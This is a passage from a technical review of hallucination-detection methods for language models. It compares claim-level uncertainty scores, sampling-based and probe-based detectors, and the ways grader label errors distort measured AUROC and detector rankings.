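Scoring an answer by its lowest claim score instead of the average reduced correlations by 0.10 to 0.17, since one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the rest of the answer.

Claim scores are more useful for editing. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the half of the claims with the lowest confidence scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 claims, the filter removed about 23 of the 28 unsupported ones, but also about 27 of the 72 supported ones. That may be worthwhile for a medical summary but not for an encyclopedia draft. The researchers also warn that the edited text sounds more confident than the original, because nothing shows where doubtful claims were removed.

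### Adding questions to sampled answers

In their work on IUQ, the method that questions the generator about each claim, Fan and colleagues used six generators, 50 biographies and 50 LongFact topics with Wikipedia articles. Each generator wrote five answers per topic, and GPT-4o labelled the claims using passages from Wikipedia. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Biographies | LongFact |
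|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Entropy of answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Claim-response entailment | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| IUQ | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The averages for the first three rows exclude GPT-4o because the researchers did not have its token probabilities. Even so, methods based on token probabilities performed much worse than sampling, and on LongFact they were nearly useless.

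One case shows how much the questions can change a score. Llama 3.3 70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer who designs racing cars, as an Irish architect. Three of the model's five biographies of him supported this claim, giving it an entailment score of 0.6. When asked only for his profession, the model answered "civil engineer" twice and "architect" once, which gave the claim a faithfulness score of 0.17.

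The average gain from such questions is small. IUQ scored 0.03 higher than claim-response entailment on biographies and 0.02 higher on LongFact. It used 47% more tokens than the graph method. On GPT-4o's biographies, it did no better than closeness centrality (0.748 against 0.749).

Fan and colleagues also tested their explanation for the gain, that an early mistake leads the model to invent details that fit it. They changed IUQ to compare the new answers with the claims that came after the one in question, since later claims cannot have caused it. Average AUROC on biographies fell from 0.864 to 0.846, compared with 0.833 for entailment alone. Over 40% of the gain over entailment alone therefore remained, so the order of the claims matters, but much of the benefit comes simply from asking again.

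These differences are also less certain than the paper's narrow confidence intervals suggest, because the paper calculates the intervals as if every claim were independent. The study has thousands of claims per generator, but they come from answers about 50 people and 50 topics, with up to five overlapping answers about each.

### Probes that need only one answer

Han and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe on hidden states did about as well as methods that draw many samples, with up to a hundred times less computation. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* found a much larger advantage for probes. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and labelled the names, dates and other entities in each answer. The researchers trained probes on about 25,000 labelled answers and tested them on new questions. The stronger version, a LoRA probe, also trains a small set of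 extra weights inside the model. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench (medical) | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Unlike the other detectors, the probes were trained on labels made in much the same way as the test labels, so they could score higher by reproducing Claude's labeling mistakes. The labels did contain errors: a person who checked 50 entities agreed with the labels on 84% of them. The probes also did well on medical questions, which were not in their training data, so they learned more than patterns specific to one set of questions. But this doesn't show how much of their lead would remain with labels from a different source.

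On LongFact, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. The drop was much smaller when probes were applied to another model's text. A LoRA probe's AUROC was then usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of the other model's own probe, which suggests that probes rely heavily on signs of error that any model can detect from the text.

At a false-positive rate of 10%, the LoRA probe found 72% of the hallucinated entities in Llama 3.3 70B's LongFact answers, while semantic entropy found 39%. The researchers still consider the probe too unreliable for practical use. When they made the model stop and decline to answer whenever the probe flagged a hallucination, meaningfully reducing errors on short factual questions also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

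### Why rankings differ

Two of these studies tested claim-response entailment on biographies written by GPT-4o, and their results were close. Fan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 on biographies of 50 people, with five samples and GPT-4o as the grader. Bouchard and colleagues measured 0.72 on biographies of 500 people, with ten samples and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the first study covered only 50 people.

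Changing the generator had a much larger effect. In the IUQ study, the same detector scored 0.90 on biographies by Qwen2, 0.17 higher than on GPT-4o's. A generator that writes accurately about famous people but invents facts about obscure ones produces many pairs that are easy for a detector to rank. Some detectors also work for one company's models but not another's. On biographies, the average token probability of an answer correlated with accuracy at 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. A ranking of detectors on one generator therefore can't be assumed to hold for all generators.

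Rankings also varied with topic in the IUQ study, where closeness centrality was slightly better than entailment on biographies and slightly worse on LongFact. These gaps are around 0.01, so a different choice of topics could easily reverse them. The gap between sampling and token probabilities is far larger and appeared on both sets of questions.

The name of a detector can also hide large differences in what researchers tested. Semantic entropy has produced all of these AUROCs:

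| What the researchers scored | Source | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* | 0.81–0.91 |
| Entities in LongFact answers | the same | 0.71–0.72 |
| Sentences in biographies | Bouchard and colleagues | 0.63–0.69 |
| Claims in biographies | the same | 0.59–0.63 |
| Claims about science and geography | the same | 0.54–0.57 |

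A reader who knew only the trivia result would expect far too much from the method on long answers.

### The case of question-based scoring

Farquhar and colleagues got good results from asking questions about each claim, while Bouchard and colleagues found that such scores rarely reached 0.65. Both studies used biographies, but they differed in almost everything else:

| | Farquhar and colleagues | Bouchard and colleagues |
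|---|---|---|
| Size of a claim | often several facts | one fact |
| Questions per claim | 6 | 1 |
| Answers per question | 3 | 6 |
| Compares the answers with the original claim | yes | no |
| Generator | GPT-4 | five newer models |
| Labels | people | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Bouchard and colleagues attribute the lower scores of question-based methods to the size of the claims, since a question about a single fact often has several correct answers. Their sentence-level results on biographies support this. When they asked about whole sentences, the best question-based AUROC rose for all five generators, from 0.62–0.65 to 0.65–0.69, while entailment's fell, leaving the two methods nearly level. On science and geography, larger units helped for only two generators. The sentence test also used two questions per unit instead of one, so the larger units may not explain all of the improvement.

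More questions should help in any case, because one bad question out of six has less influence on the average.

The fourth row of the table may matter just as much. Suppose the generator wrote that Varnholt was born in Lübeck (c2), but answers "Kiel" every time it is asked for the birthplace. The version of the detector that Bouchard and colleagues tested compares the answers only with each other. Because they all agree, c2 gets full confidence even though every answer contradicts it. Farquhar and colleagues include the original claim in the comparison, so with three answers of "Kiel" the entropy is 0.56 instead of 0, which lowers the confidence in c2.

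The IUQ results fit this explanation. The score that used only the entropy of the new answers was weak, at 0.70 on biographies. IUQ, which compares the answers with the claims, did better than the entailment score. But IUQ also includes that score, so the experiment doesn't show how well the comparison would work alone.

Systematic label errors could explain why question-based scores lagged behind entailment within one study, but random errors cannot, because both methods were scored against the same labels. Suppose Varnholt did win the Halder Medal, but her Wikipedia article and most of the sampled biographies omit it. The entailment detector then gives c5 a low score and appears to be right. A generator that has learned about the medal will name it whenever asked, so the question-based detector gives c5 a high score and appears to be wrong. Labels from people who search beyond one article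 would remove this penalty. Researchers could measure each effect by rerunning the question-based detector on the same answers and changing one row of the table at a time.

### How old the tested generators are

None of the generators in these comparisons is newer than mid-2025. The LUQ study used models from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are from 2024, and Llama 4 Maverick and the two Gemini 2.5 models are from 2025.

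*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use, with open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The results confirm that detector rankings depend on the task and the generator. Detection based on a model's stated confidence was especially unstable. Access to a model's internal signals raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve detectors. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as a whole, because smaller units are hard to define consistently across such different tasks, so the results don't show whether a detector can find the false claim in a biography.

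Hallucinations may be harder to detect in the output of more accurate generators. Detection AUROC on biographies was lowest for GPT-4o in both studies that included it, and GPT-4 had the weakest correlation in the LUQ study. The exception was science and geography, where GPT-4o was the most accurate generator and had the second-highest AUROC. Newer models make fewer errors on well-documented topics, but if the trend that Tan and colleagues found continues, they will repeat a larger share of those errors in every sample. An AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-4o could then overstate how well the same detector works on its successors.

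## What errors in the labels do to a detector's measured performance

Label errors that are unrelated to the detectors' scores make every detector look weaker than it is, but the better detectors should still rank higher. If the errors are related to a detector's scores, that detector can look better than it is and rank above one that is actually better.

A claim is correct or incorrect regardless of whether it is labeled "supported" or "not supported."

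### Errors unrelated to the scores

Santilli and colleagues derive the effect from *P*, the share of "supported" labels that are right, and *N*, the share of "not supported" labels that are right. They call these the true positive rate and true negative rate, but those names usually mean the share of correct claims that the grader accepts and the share of incorrect claims that it rejects.

AUROC compares pairs of claims with different labels. Either label can be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. Suppose *P* is 0.95, *N* is 0.80 and the detector's true AUROC, *A*, is 0.80:

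| Claim labelled "supported" | Claim labelled "not supported" | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | *PN* = 0.76 | *A* = 0.80 |
| correct | correct | *P*(1 − *N*) = 0.19 | 0.50 |
| incorrect | incorrect | (1 − *P*)*N* = 0.04 | 0.50 |
| incorrect | correct | (1 − *P*)(1 − *N*) = 0.01 | 1 − *A* = 0.20 |

The detector is equally likely to rank two correct claims, or two incorrect ones, in either order, which explains the 0.50. When both labels are wrong, the detector gets credit only for ranking an incorrect claim above a correct one.

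Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 0.608 + 0.095 + 0.020 + 0.002 = 0.725. In general, the sum simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*A* − 0.5) × (*P* + *N* − 1)

Here the factor *P* + *N* − 1 is 0.75, so the detector's lead over chance falls from 0.30 to 0.225.

The factor depends on the labels, not the detector, so every detector's score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion. The detectors' expected order stays the same as long as *P* + *N* is more than 1. If *P* + *N* equals 1, the labels contain no information about correctness and every detector scores 0.5.

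The result predates language-model detectors. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive the same linear relation for classifiers trained on unreliable labels. They credit Menon and colleagues (2015) with showing that the ranking that does best on such labels also does best on clean ones.

Santilli and colleagues call AUROC under unrelated errors "noisy but *unbiased*" in their main text, but describe it as biased toward 0.5 in their appendix. The appendix is right. Adding more claims makes the estimate more stable, but it converges to 0.725, not 0.80.

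The smaller differences also make detectors harder to tell apart. If two detectors have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77, their measured AUROCs differ by only 0.0225 when the factor is 0.75. Chance variation between samples of answers does not shrink with the difference, so a study needs roughly 1.8 times as many answers (1/0.75²) to detect it as it would with error-free labels. With a factor of 0.4, it needs about six times as many.

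### Why the same grader can shrink some scores more than others

If half the claims are correct and the grader gets each label wrong with probability *p*, then *P* and *N* are both 1 − *p*. The formula becomes

measured AUROC = *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*

which is the version in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Amit and colleagues, whose synthetic benchmark avoids label errors altogether, reach the same result by another route. They show that *k* random errors among *n* labels shift AUROC by about (*k*/*n*) × |2*A* − 1|. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.90, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one at chance stays at 0.50. Their simulations with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels wrong matched this formula.

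But factuality data are rarely balanced. If 90% of claims are correct and the grader still mislabels 10% of correct claims and 10% of incorrect ones, half of its "not supported" labels are wrong. *P* is then 0.99 and *N* is 0.50, and the detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.65 instead of the 0.74 it scores on balanced data.

The effect of the error rate is easier to see with a fixed grader. Suppose it accepts 30% of incorrect claims and rejects 10% of correct ones, and that the detector's true AUROC is always 0.80:

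| Incorrect claims | *P* | *N* | Factor | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The detector and the grader are equally good in all three rows, yet the detector looks much worse on the most accurate generator. This effect could partly explain the low AUROCs on GPT-4o's biographies, where Bouchard and colleagues measured 0.72 for claim-response entailment, against 0.77 for GPT-4o mini, which had fewer supported claims. If their grader had accepted 10% of incorrect claims and rejected 5% of correct ones, independently of the scores, the true values would be about 0.78 and 0.82. The gap would shrink from 0.05 to 0.035, or to 0.015 with the poorer grader in the table. Their grader's real error rates may differ from both sets of assumed rates, but differences in AUROC between generators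 partly reflect how often each generator is wrong.

The same applies across sets of questions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) had people label 900 short answers from three generators to compare automatic sources of labels. The annotators found hallucinations in 72% of answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and in 30% of answers to the trivia set TriviaQA. The grader in the table would have a factor of 0.48 on HotpotQA and 0.63 on TriviaQA.

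### Errors related to the scores

The derivation assumes conditional independence, meaning that among equally correct claims, the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's confidence. Without that assumption, the effect of an error depends on which claim the grader mislabels.

The Varnholt biography has a measured AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89. If exactly one of its six labels is wrong, the true AUROC depends on which one:

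| Wrong label | Confidence | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| c1 is incorrect, but labelled "supported" | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| c2 is incorrect, but labelled "supported" | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| c3 is correct, but labelled "not supported" | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| c4 is incorrect, but labelled "supported" | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| c5 is correct, but labelled "not supported" | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| c6 is correct, but labelled "not supported" | 0.0 | 0.625 |

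If Varnholt studied in both Munich and Dresden, and the encyclopedia mentions only Dresden, the scorer wrongly rejected c3. In that case the detector ranked every claim correctly, but the wrong label makes its ranking look worse than it was. If she died in 1987 and the encyclopedia has the wrong year, the scorer wrongly rejected c6. The detector then gave a correct claim the lowest possible confidence, but this error is counted as a success.

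A wrong label raises the detector's measured performance when it agrees with the detector's score and lowers it when it disagrees. The label errors on c1 (a mistake that the encyclopedia shares with the generator) and c5 (a real medal that the article and most samples omit) both raise measured performance.

Each label affects AUROC less as the number of claims grows, but the effects of errors that correlate with the detector's scores can still accumulate. Amit and colleagues show that *k* label errors can move AUROC by up to about 2*k*/*n* when the classes are balanced. Among 1,000 claims, 50 random errors would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 by about 0.03, while the 50 most damaging errors could move it by 0.10. Random errors don't change the average AUROC of a detector that is no better than chance, but badly placed errors could still raise or lower it by 0.10.

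### How the order of two detectors can change

An invented example with 200 claims shows a reversal. Half of the claims are correct, but the encyclopedia omits 20 of these, and the scorer labels them "not supported". All its other labels are right. Two detectors give each claim either high or low confidence:

| Claims | Entailment detector: high | Question-based detector: high |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct, in the encyclopedia | 64 | 60 |
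| 20 correct, omitted | 0 | 15 |
| 100 incorrect | 20 | 20 |
| **True AUROC** | **0.72** | **0.78** |
| **Measured AUROC** | **0.82** | **0.73** |

The entailment detector gives low confidence to all 20 omitted claims, because the sampled answers leave out the same obscure facts as the encyclopedia. These are 20 mistakes by the detector, but the scorer counts them as successes. The question-based detector tests each fact with a direct question and gives high confidence to 75% of the correct claims, whether or not the encyclopedia contains them. Its score falls as the formula for unrelated errors predicts, with *P* = 1 and *N* = 0.83. As a result, the question-based detector scores 0.09 lower than the entailment detector, even though it is the better of the two.

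Santilli and colleagues conclude more generally that measured AUROC will be higher than true AUROC if the grader is more likely to wrongly accept an answer when the detector is confident in it. Their inequality shows only that the measured value is higher than it would be with the same number of unrelated errors. In the first example, that means higher than 0.725 but not necessarily higher than 0.80, because the errors still pull the measured value towards 0.5.

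*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a formula for errors that depend on the individual case. In the notation used here, it is

measured AUROC = *A*ᵣ × *PN* − *A*ᵥ × (1 − *P*)(1 − *N*) + ½ × [(1 − *P*) + (1 − *N*)]

where *A*ᵣ is the true AUROC among claims with right labels and *A*ᵥ is the true AUROC among claims with wrong ones. It allows for a detector that ranks the mislabelled claims better or worse than the rest. But for pairs with one right and one wrong label, it assumes that the detector does no better than a coin flip. That assumption fails when the errors follow the scores. For the entailment detector in the example, the formula gives 0.75 instead of 0.82, because the detector wins 90% of the pairs that set a well-known correct claim against an omitted one. The formula can therefore understate exactly the kind of distortion that matters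 most.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the 2015 result to some errors that vary from case to case, such as human annotators making more mistakes on borderline cases. These results concern finding the best possible ranking, so they don't guarantee that two imperfect detectors will keep their order when the labels contain errors.

### Correcting a measured score

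A researcher who knows *P* and *N* can reverse the formula:

*A* = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (*P* + *N* − 1)

To estimate *P* and *N*, people check a random sample of the "supported" labels and another of the "not supported" ones. Small samples leave these estimates uncertain. If 40 of 50 "not supported" labels turn out to be right, *N* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.89. With *P* at 0.95, a measured AUROC of 0.725 would then correspond to a true value between 0.77 and 0.86. The people checking also have to look beyond the scorer's own reference text. Otherwise they will find the grader's misreadings but miss correct claims that the text omits.

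The correction can make the estimate less accurate if label errors are related to the detector's confidence. In the invented example, it raises the entailment detector's measured 0.82 to 0.88, further from the true 0.72. A hand check should therefore record the detector's confidence for each label, so that the researcher can see whether wrong labels are more common at one end of the scale.

### Calibration is more fragile

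Unrelated errors can change how detectors rank on calibration, even though they preserve the expected ranking on AUROC. For example, a perfectly calibrated detector might be tested against the grader that accepts 30% of incorrect claims and rejects 10% of correct ones. Among claims with a confidence of 0.9, the grader accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. Among claims with a confidence of 0.2, it accepts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. The detector therefore looks overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence.

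Another detector that gave the same claims confidences of 0.84 and 0.42 would look perfectly calibrated, although both figures are wrong. Rescaling a detector's scores to fit the same grader's labels produces this result automatically. The detector then predicts the grader's verdicts instead of the truth, and testing it on more labels from that grader can't reveal the error.

### Answer length in short-answer tests

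Santilli and colleagues tested whether such distortions occur in practice. They took questions from four datasets, asked four small open models to answer each "in a single brief but complete sentence", and scored the answers with eight kinds of detector. They then calculated the detectors' AUROCs using labels from seven automatic methods. Changing the labelling method changed the detectors' ranking as well as their AUROCs.

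One of these methods, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. The score is usually an F1 score, which combines the share of the answer that matches with the share of the reference that matches. Suppose the question is who designed the Karsee Bridge and the reference answer is "Ilse Varnholt". The full sentence "The Karsee Bridge was designed by Ilse Varnholt" shares two of its eight words with the reference and scores 0.4. The wrong answer "Ilse Brandt" scores 0.5, so no threshold can accept the right answer and reject the wrong one.

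Detectors that multiply token probabilities share ROUGE-L's bias against long answers. When ROUGE-L marks a long but correct answer as wrong, the incorrect label matches their scores and raises their AUROC. A detector that counts the words in an answer benefits in the same way. Several other detectors' scores also correlated with length, some positively and some negatively, so the same labels could help one detector and hurt another.

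To find out which labels to trust, the researchers had four people judge each of 450 answers from one of the models. Two graders based on language models agreed most closely with the people. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores the length of the answer and requires every word of the reference to appear in order came next. The ranking of the detectors was more stable across these three methods than across the others. But this version of ROUGE-L accepts an answer that lists several guesses as long as one of them is right.

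*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* points out that standard implementations of BLEU, another word-matching measure, return zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so BLEU marks most answers as wrong whether or not they are correct.

Graders based on language models avoid these problems, but Santilli and colleagues expect these graders to have others that are harder to spot. For example, they suggest that a grader's verdict and a model's stated confidence might both depend on an answer's vocabulary or style, but they don't test this.

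### Choosing labels that favour a detector

If results depend on the labels, a researcher can make a detector look good by choosing the right ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measured how far this can go with 14 detectors. The reference was an average over several language-model graders. For each detector, the researchers then chose the labelling method that gave it the best rank, and counted how often it reached the top three:

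| Detector | Reference labels | Most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 19% |

Of the 14 detectors, 13 scored higher with favourable labels. Some gain was inevitable, since picking the best of several results can only help, but the gains were strikingly large. Even answer length ranked in the top three in more than half of the cases.

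A team can make the same selection without bad intentions, by trying a few graders while developing a detector and keeping the one that gives the clearest results. Using only language-model graders reduces the scope for this selection but does not eliminate it. With a single language-model grader, the choice of model, prompt and random sample could give a detector's AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is larger than many of the gaps between leading detectors. Teams can address this by choosing the labelling method before looking at any detector's results, or by reporting results for all the methods they tried.

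### Label errors hide the best detectors

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) examines how researchers deal with this problem in 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. Of these, 61 used automatic labels, and only 14 of the 61 checked them against human judgments. Ilia and Aziz couldn't identify the labelling method in seven of the 67 papers.

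The few long-form studies in the survey did better than this average. Four papers used FActScore, including the ones that introduced LUQ and atomic calibration. Three of the four also had human labels or a human check.

Ilia and Aziz then ran their own test with seven detectors and four small Llama and Qwen models. They used three types of question, which were TriviaQA questions, ambiguous AmbigQA questions and unambiguous AmbigQA questions. A person labelled 100 answers for each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. The automatic graders ranged from exact matching to GPT-5.4-mini, and the researchers grouped them as good (F1 above 0.7), medium (0.3 to 0.7) or poor (below 0.3) by how well they reproduced the human labels.

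Averaged over the 12 combinations, or 11 for the medium graders, automatic labels changed the detectors' AUROCs as follows:

| Detector, ranked by human labels | AUROC with human labels | Good graders | Medium graders | Poor graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Worst | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

The best detectors' AUROCs fell the most. With good graders, the pattern is close to what label errors unrelated to the detectors' scores would produce. Multiplying each AUROC's distance from 0.5 by about 0.86 would lower the three AUROCs by 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. With poor graders, the worst detector's average AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.70. Unrelated errors can't explain that rise, because they would have pulled the average towards 0.5.

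Ranks changed in the same way. The detector that was best by human labels had an average rank of 1.7 with good graders and 4.4 with poor ones. A random order would give it an average rank of 4.

Poor graders raised the best detector's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.15 in the three combinations where that detector used the probability of the answer's words. They lowered it in eight of the other nine. Length is a plausible explanation, consistent with the earlier findings, because the poor graders included exact matching and BLEU, which are sensitive to length. However, Ilia and Aziz did not test length separately.

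Part of the overall pattern also comes from how the researchers chose the detectors. On 100 answers, the detector that scored best by human labels probably had some luck and the one that scored worst some bad luck, so any other set of labels would tend to bring their scores closer together. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the results were similar when a second person labelled two of the 12 sets (agreeing with the first at a kappa of 0.88 and 0.75) and when the researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples of the questions.

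A grader's overall accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would rank detectors. Even among graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others, because F1 counts errors without regard to the detector's confidence. When a grader rejects a correct answer, it wrongly lowers the detector's score if the detector had high confidence in that answer and wrongly raises it if the detector had low confidence. The errors largely cancel out when both happen about equally often. For example, the errors of a lenient ROUGE-L grader had little overall effect on the score of semantic entropy but lowered the score of stated confidence.

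Ilia and Aziz therefore advise testing a grader on the comparison it will be used for. The researcher labels some answers by hand, computes every detector's AUROC once with the human labels and once with the grader's, and compares the two rankings. In their tests, 100 answers were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. The result applies only to the detectors, generator and questions in the test, so a grader validated in another paper may still distort a new comparison.

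### From short answers to claims

All these experiments used short answers, and Ilia and Aziz leave long-form answers to future work. The same algebra applies whether the labels are on answers or on claims, so for long-form answers *P* and *N* can describe the claim labels. For example, Min and colleagues searched the web and found that 3 of 30 unsupported claims were true, so omissions alone would put *N* at about 0.9 for that kind of claim.

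The bias towards short answers probably matters less with factuality scorers, because they don't match a claim's words to a short reference answer and the claims are already short.

Santilli and colleagues also suggest that rare words could raise a detector's uncertainty and lower an answer's overlap with the reference, so that the grader wrongly rejects it. Rare facts could have a similar effect for claims, because sampled answers and encyclopedias both tend to omit them. This could explain part of the lead that detectors that penalise omissions had in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison.

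Errors on claims also come in groups. If a scorer retrieves the article about the painter Ilse Varnholt instead of the engineer of the same name, it may mislabel most of a biography. The formula for unrelated errors still holds on average if such mix-ups are unrelated to the detector's scores, but a few wrong articles can then change the result as much as many scattered errors. That condition may not hold, because a generator may also be least sure about people with common names or short articles.

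Direct evidence from long answers is limited. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* replaced Claude Sonnet 4's labels with Claude Opus 4's on 224 answers. AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. If the probes had mainly learned mistakes peculiar to Sonnet, their AUROCs should have fallen. The test can't rule out that the probes learned mistakes both Claude models make, and it compared only two probes of the same type. In the LUQ study, switching to human ratings reversed the order of two closely matched detectors.

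*MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark with labels for individual claims, has the kind of data a stronger test would need. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled all its claims for a total of about $50, and two people labelled 865 of them, from 200 answers. With both sets of labels, a researcher can estimate *P* and *N* for each grader, check the detector's confidence where a grader disagrees with the human labels, and recompute every detector's AUROC with the human labels.

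## Why agreement between separately built scorers counts against shared bias

When one detector beats another, researchers can rarely tell from one scorer's labels alone whether the lead is real, but they can repeat the comparison with labels from a second scorer. If a quirk of the first scorer produced the lead, a second scorer without that quirk should not reproduce it.

In the invented example with 200 claims, the entailment detector appeared to beat the question-based one by 0.82 to 0.73 because the encyclopedia and the sampled answers omitted the same 20 true facts. If people label the 200 claims after searching the whole web, they find the missing facts, and the question-based detector leads by 0.78 to 0.72. If another language model labels the claims using the same encyclopedia, it rejects the same 20, and the entailment detector still appears better. Only the web search could have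 exposed the mistake, because the second model relied on the same incomplete source.

This argument is also why researchers compare a detector with a factuality scorer. The two use different material, so an AUROC well above 0.5 suggests that both respond to something about the claims themselves. That could be whether the claims are true, but it could also be how often people write about them.

### Convergent validity

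Psychologists faced this problem early because nobody can measure honesty or intelligence directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that researchers usually validate a test by showing that an independent measure of the same trait gives similar results, which is called convergent validity.

Reliability is agreement between two measurements made by methods as similar as possible, whereas validity requires agreement between methods as different as possible. Most real comparisons fall in between, because independence is a matter of degree. Running one grader twice on the same claims tests reliability. Changing the grader but keeping the claims and the encyclopedia comes slightly closer to testing validity, and asking people to research each answer from scratch comes much closer.

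A high correlation between two tests can still mislead, because it may come from a shared feature of their method. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring several traits, each by several methods. One of their examples was a 1934 study of schoolchildren that used ratings by classmates and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. A halo effect, in which a general impression of each child influences the ratings of individual traits, would explain both results.

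For hallucination detectors, the second "trait" could be how well known a fact is. If a detector's confidence follows this as closely as it follows the labels, its agreement with the scorer is weak evidence that it tracks truth. A study that reports only the correlation between detector and scorer can't show whether this is happening. Campbell and Fiske complained that most published evidence covered only one trait measured by two methods, and most checks on factuality scorers still have this limitation.

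### Robustness analysis

The philosopher William Wimsatt generalised the idea in a chapter for a book honouring Campbell. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, called a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. His analysis has four steps:

1. Examine several independent ways of measuring or deriving the result.
2. Look for what stays the same across them.
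3. Work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any failures to agree.

The mathematics comes from engineering. If *m* independent routes lead to a result and each fails with probability *p*, they all fail with probability *p*ᵐ. Three routes that each fail 10% of the time all fail only 0.1% of the time. But if a hidden fault disables every route at once in 5% of cases, the probability of total failure is at least 5%, however many routes a researcher adds.

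Wimsatt's own cautionary example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps whole groups survive or reproduce. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. But in his experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing selection on individuals.

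Wade then compared the models' assumptions and found five common ones. Every model included at least three of these, and five models included all five. Each assumption was unrealistic and made group selection look weaker. Although the models came from different biologists, some sympathetic to group selection and some sceptical, they were not independent.

FActScore, OpenFActScore and VeriScore come from different teams, but all three use a language model to extract claims, and all three count a claim as unsupported if their source doesn't mention it. FActScore and OpenFActScore also check claims against the same encyclopedia. If the scorers agree that a claim about an obscure medal is unsupported, that may be only because of these shared features.

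### The argument in probabilities

Call a result an artefact if a quirk of the first scorer produced it. When a second scorer gives the same result, the odds of an artefact change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(agree | artefact) / P(agree | real)

Suppose the researcher starts with even odds. A second scorer without the quirk has a 0.9 chance of agreeing if the result is real and a 0.2 chance if it is an artefact. After agreement, the probability of an artefact is

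0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

If the second scorer has the same quirk, it might agree with probability 0.8 even when the result is an artefact. Its agreement then lowers the probability of an artefact only from 0.50 to 0.47. Thirteen agreeing scorers with the quirk would provide about as much evidence as one without it, even if they had nothing else in common.

Usually the researcher doesn't know whether the second scorer has the quirk. With the same numbers, the result depends on how likely that is:

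| Chance that the second scorer has the quirk | Chance of an artefact after agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.47 |

Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. If a scorer without the quirk fails to reproduce the result, the probability of an artefact rises from 0.50 to 0.89. It still rises to 0.67 if the scorer has the quirk.

The assumed 0.2 also depends on what counts as agreement. If two detectors are equally good and a quirk of the first scorer put one ahead, a second scorer has about a 50% chance of putting the same one ahead. Agreement on the order of two detectors is therefore weak evidence that one is better. A second scorer is much less likely to reproduce the size of the lead, or the order of many detectors, by chance.

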